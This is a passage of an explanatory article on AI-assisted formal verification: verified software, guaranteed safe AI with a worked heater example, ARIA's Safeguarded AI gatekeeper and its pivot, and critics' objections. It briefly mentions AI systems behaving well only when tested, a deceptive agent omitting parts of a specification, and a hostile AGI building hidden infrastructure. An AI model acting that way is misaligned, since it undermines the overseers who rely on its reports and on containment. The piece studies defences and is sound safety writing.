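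Chaudhuri and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are about three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in them could make a valid proof misleading. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

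The libsignal code was unmodified, so this is good evidence that AI can verify software not designed for proof. But Signal was a favourable case because cryptographers had published and studied its protocol for years and knew which properties to ask for. Few operators of old industrial equipment have similar research to draw on.

### Getting proofs into power stations and water works

Proofs about software assume that the hardware matches its description, and that the description includes everything an attacker can observe. A failing memory chip can break the first assumption. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, broke the second because programs that gave correct results still revealed secret data through the time they took. More detailed hardware models can cover some of these effects, but they require longer specifications and harder proofs.

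The safety of infrastructure also depends on its physical environment. A controller may provably close a valve whenever the pressure reading passes 10 bar, but the pipe can still burst if the sensor sticks at 8. A proof about the pipe would need a model of the sensor, the valve and the fluid. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that accurate models of the physical world are very hard to obtain. Its argument concerns AI systems, but it also applies to a waterworks. Engineers can reduce the risk with extra sensors and mechanical safety valves, which don't depend on the proof.

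A more basic difficulty with old devices is that somebody has to write and install the verified software, even if the manufacturer has abandoned the product. In one of Atlas's own examples, the US government disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state hackers had used to hide attacks on infrastructure. Most of the routers were so old that their manufacturers no longer issued security updates, so a verified replacement for their software would have faced the same obstacle as a patch.

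Verification avoids this obstacle only when the proof succeeds on the exact program already in the device. The owner then knows that the program has none of the flaws the proof covers, and nobody has to install anything. If the proof fails because of a real bug, the owner learns that the device is unsafe but still has to repair, isolate or replace it.

Operators may have little reason to pay for verified systems. A utility that replaces a working controller pays for the new unit, the shutdown and the tests, while its customers bear much of the cost of a blackout. The utility may also struggle to judge what it is buying. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A supplier could use the phrase for a controller that never crashes or for one that always stops a pump at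 the right level.

Shared libraries are a more promising place to start, because one funder can pay for a proof that benefits many operators. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. For larger codebases, it recommends other protections that scale better. Atlas also wanted to educate policymakers about funding, but its two-page paper contains no plan for persuading owners of old controllers to replace them.

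## Could the same method make AI itself safe?

The proofs described so far concern ordinary software. Many supporters of AI-assisted verification also hope that it will protect people from AI, though they have different approaches in mind. Some hope AI can write verified software, which would leave a hostile AI system with fewer flaws to exploit. Others want people to accept an AI system's outputs, such as programs or control commands, only when they come with a proof that they meet a safety specification. The most ambitious hope is to prove that an AI model is itself safe, whatever anyone asks it to do.

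Success at one of these may reveal little about the others. Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries are strong evidence that AI can verify software, but they don't prove anything about Claude itself.

### What Atlas claimed

Atlas argued for verified software and for checking AI outputs. In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, Miyazono proposed "external safeguards that limit AI outputs". People would specify baseline safety requirements, an AI system would produce candidate solutions with evidence that they meet them, and software that doesn't use machine learning would check the evidence. The announcement doesn't propose proving anything about a model's internals.

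Miyazono presented this as an addition to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, and called it "highly compatible" with existing techniques. One such technique is Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs against written principles. Applying a principle such as "be honest" takes judgement, but a rule that a program must never delete files outside its own folder is precise enough for a checker to verify. Miyazono suggested that such rules could form a first safety baseline, leaving the rest to the model's judgement.

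The toolchain report Windham co-wrote is about AI-written verified software. No source records his views on proof-checked outputs in general or on proofs of a model's safety.

### World model, specification and verifier

Atlas based its plan on the ideas of David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had worked closely with Miyazono at Protocol Labs before joining ARIA. A month after Atlas's announcement, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these and similar proposals a common name and definition. The paper has 17 authors and came out of the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, a Berkeley meeting for researchers who had arrived at similar ideas independently.

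Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is a weak way to show that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They therefore want a guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Suppose an AI system sets the heater on a chemical tank once a minute. The world model has to describe what the system's actions do to its surroundings. Here, each step on the heater's dial adds 2 degrees a minute, and the tank loses between 1 and 3 degrees to the air. If the temperature is T and the AI chooses setting h, then

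next temperature = T + 2h − loss, where 1 ≤ loss ≤ 3.

The safety specification has to state which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the tank never passes 100 degrees. The verifier has to show that the specification holds in every case the world model allows. The worst case is the smallest loss, so the verifier accepts a setting only if

T + 2h − 1 ≤ 100.

At 95 degrees it accepts setting 3, which can bring the tank to 100 at most, and rejects setting 4, which could bring it to 102. If the AI proposes no acceptable setting, the controller can switch the heater off, which always cools the tank.

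The AI system here could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only needs to check the setting it chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues stress this advantage. Checking outputs is different from proving the network itself safe, which would require showing that it chooses an acceptable setting at every possible temperature.

The guarantee depends on an accurate world model, though. If someone insulates the tank better and it loses no heat for a minute, the accepted setting of 3 takes it from 95 to 101 degrees, so the tank overheats even though the proof contains no mistake.

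Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)^n

that the system will meet the specification in reality. With one chance in a thousand of error per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. To reach 99%, the chance of error would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. It may be possible to establish that for a tank, but it is hard to see how anyone could for an economy.

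They rank possible world models from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. They also rank specifications, up to a complete statement of everything humans might want, though most practical proposals would fall well below that. A collision rule for a robot is fairly easy to write, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a model of what people will do with the advice.

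### Proof as the only path

The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took a stronger position in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that only proof can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, both later co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper.

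Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that a proof is easy to check even when it was very hard to find. People can therefore demand proofs from an AI system they don't trust. They would build this requirement into hardware. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. The DNA synthesiser, the drones and the chips running the AI would not run without a proof of safety.

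The logic is sound, but a proof protects people only from what the theorem rules out. An AI system that can't break the heater rule may still notice the new insulation.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove a large language model safe as it stands. They consider the inner workings of such models too messy to verify easily, and expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark (2025) still recommended this approach two years later in *Provably Safe AI*. He reported that AI systems given a human-written specification had produced a program and a valid proof in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those results predate the much stronger systems of 2026.

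Even perfect scores on such problems wouldn't show that a program can replace a neural network. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that translates or holds a conversation as well as a language model does. Tegmark conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a larger share of what they have learned into code. His plan depends heavily on this conjecture, and he offers no direct evidence for it in his talk.

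### Atlas's place beside ARIA

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, Safeguarded AI, had £59 million to develop the approach. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another AI system stays within agreed limits. One part of the programme would develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems that could pass the checks, and the third would try them in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

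This plan did include proofs about specialised AI models. Researchers would train a neural network to control a complex system and prove a limit on its probability of failure within a mathematical model of that system. That is much easier than proving a general chatbot safe, because the network has one task and a known environment.

Dalrymple also hoped to change how governments and companies compete. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he argued that they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with such guarantees, provided the approach made powerful AI safe to release within 15 years and meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could.

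Atlas wanted to build an ecosystem around this programme, without ARIA funding. ARIA would study the foundations, while Atlas would build prototypes, find users and help put the technology into use. In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, Miyazono imagined government departments using narrow AI tools built this way for review work, so that they would be more prepared to adopt ARIA's results later.

Atlas tried to extend specifications beyond software with its toxicity-forecasting competition. Miyazono modelled it on CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein structures before the measured structures become public. He thought a list of bioactivity parameters might serve as the specification language. For instance, a specification might limit how strongly a molecule binds to a particular receptor. A model could predict the binding strength, and a laboratory could check the prediction.

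This was a sensible test because it would have measured how well the models predict, which no proof can establish. But a good forecast would still be an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Atlas doesn't seem to have held the competition after Miyazono set it aside in 2024.

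Atlas was more active in bringing researchers together. Miyazono organised the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025 with Nora Ammann of ARIA and Ben Goldhaber of the Future of Life Foundation. The speakers included Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Miyazono told supporters that about 40 experts had attended and that he hoped a large collaboration would follow. The summit's page doesn't list Windham as an organiser or speaker.

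### Where a proof stops

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used library for property-based testing, criticised these hopes in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks that many papers promise too much. He distinguishes the property people care about, the specification meant to ensure it, the implementation, and reality. For the tank, the property is that nothing overheats, the specification is the 100-degree limit, the implementation is the controller's code, and reality is hot liquid in a steel vessel. A proof shows that the code meets the specification. People have to check the other connections by validating the specification and measuring the tank.

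Hatfield-Dodds considers it completely intractable to prove things about a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers, so he thinks that simplifying the proofs by treating the numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant to the real model.

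*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a PLDI keynote abstract, disputes part of this. It describes methods for certifying particular properties of AI systems, including secure code generation and a low risk of catastrophic conversations, with stronger guarantees than ordinary tests give. If the methods work as described, "completely intractable" is too strong, though certifying one kind of risk falls far short of proving a model safe. Neither side's argument affects verified software or checked outputs, because checking them doesn't require examining the model's internals.

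Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the world model. He thinks guaranteed safe AI just moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is persuasive for the tank, because an engineer can measure heat loss much more easily than anyone can inspect a neural network. They also argue that if AI can become dangerous by carrying out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. That argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while the defender's model has to cover every plan the attacker might try.

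Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues against physical guarantees in more detail. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this covered only faults in the program. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

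Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a human body could require simulating that body for years. Better AI provers don't remove this difficulty, because it comes from missing models and measurements.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that Dickson was attacking a demand nobody needs to make. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never make certain pathogens. That is mostly a claim about software, since the program can compare each order with a list, so the proof doesn't need the simulation. But it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Tegmark and Omohundro did ask for more, as they wanted biochemical designs to be "provably safe for humans".

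Dickson is less fair to the broader proposal when he suggests that its advocates mostly want guaranteed failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing power.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check which model is answering, so a proof about that model is of little use. A proof about an AI's output mostly avoids this problem, because the user can run the checker on the exact program they received. Dickson accepts that verifying code is worthwhile and recommends it for the software that runs power plants and water treatment.

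In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He wants engineers to design systems so that their safety can be proved, which is easier than proving properties of existing systems. His main concern is building infrastructure that AI can't attack, and he considers it hugely important that people can safely use an untrusted AI system's designs after checking the proofs.

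Another commenter raised a problem that applies to software too. It is possible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but much harder to prove that it harms nothing else. The program might send a series of harmless-looking requests to a database elsewhere on the internet and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might reach. Checking outputs therefore works best when an output has few ways to affect the rest of the world, or when the systems it can reach are also verified.

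Omohundro's focus on infrastructure would help with the database, but a third commenter pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge issue and said he didn't yet understand it very well.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so people will still use neural networks and face the risks. He also thinks restricting AI to tools wouldn't last, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

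### From guarantees to security

ARIA has since moved its programme towards verified software. In April 2025, nine teams were working on applications of the original design, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). By late November, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part and redirected the £18 million set aside for it to tooling. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

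ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. It had hoped to show that AI with guarantees could be a safer alternative to general chat access, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* concedes that events had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safe alternative is much less useful if everyone can also use the dangerous version.

Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser, as director. In May 2026 she set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* with two parts, tooling and applications. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects in this area, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Energy grids and medical devices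 remain possible later applications.

Quinn Dougherty, whose newsletter had covered guaranteed safe AI since July 2024, made a similar change in late 2025, replacing "guaranteed safe AI" in the newsletter's name with a reference to securing AI with formal methods. Dougherty still liked the 2024 paper but thought that the word "guarantee" hid the need for several imperfect layers of defence. It also seemed to Dougherty that there was more to gain from fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody was doing.

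ARIA and Dougherty didn't attribute these changes to the critics, but their new aims, such as containment, are easier to defend against the critics' objections. The seL4 kernel confined an attacker to the helicopter's camera system without any proof about the software inside. A verified compartment could similarly stop an AI agent from opening files or network connections without permission. But if the agent may send its user advice or code, the compartment can't determine whether using either would be harmful.

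The new plan doesn't remove the need for alignment either. Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up formal methods without anyone trusting them blindly, but lists as an open question how much this depends on the agents being aligned and reliable. For instance, if a deceptive agent helped write a specification, a person would have to notice what it had left out.
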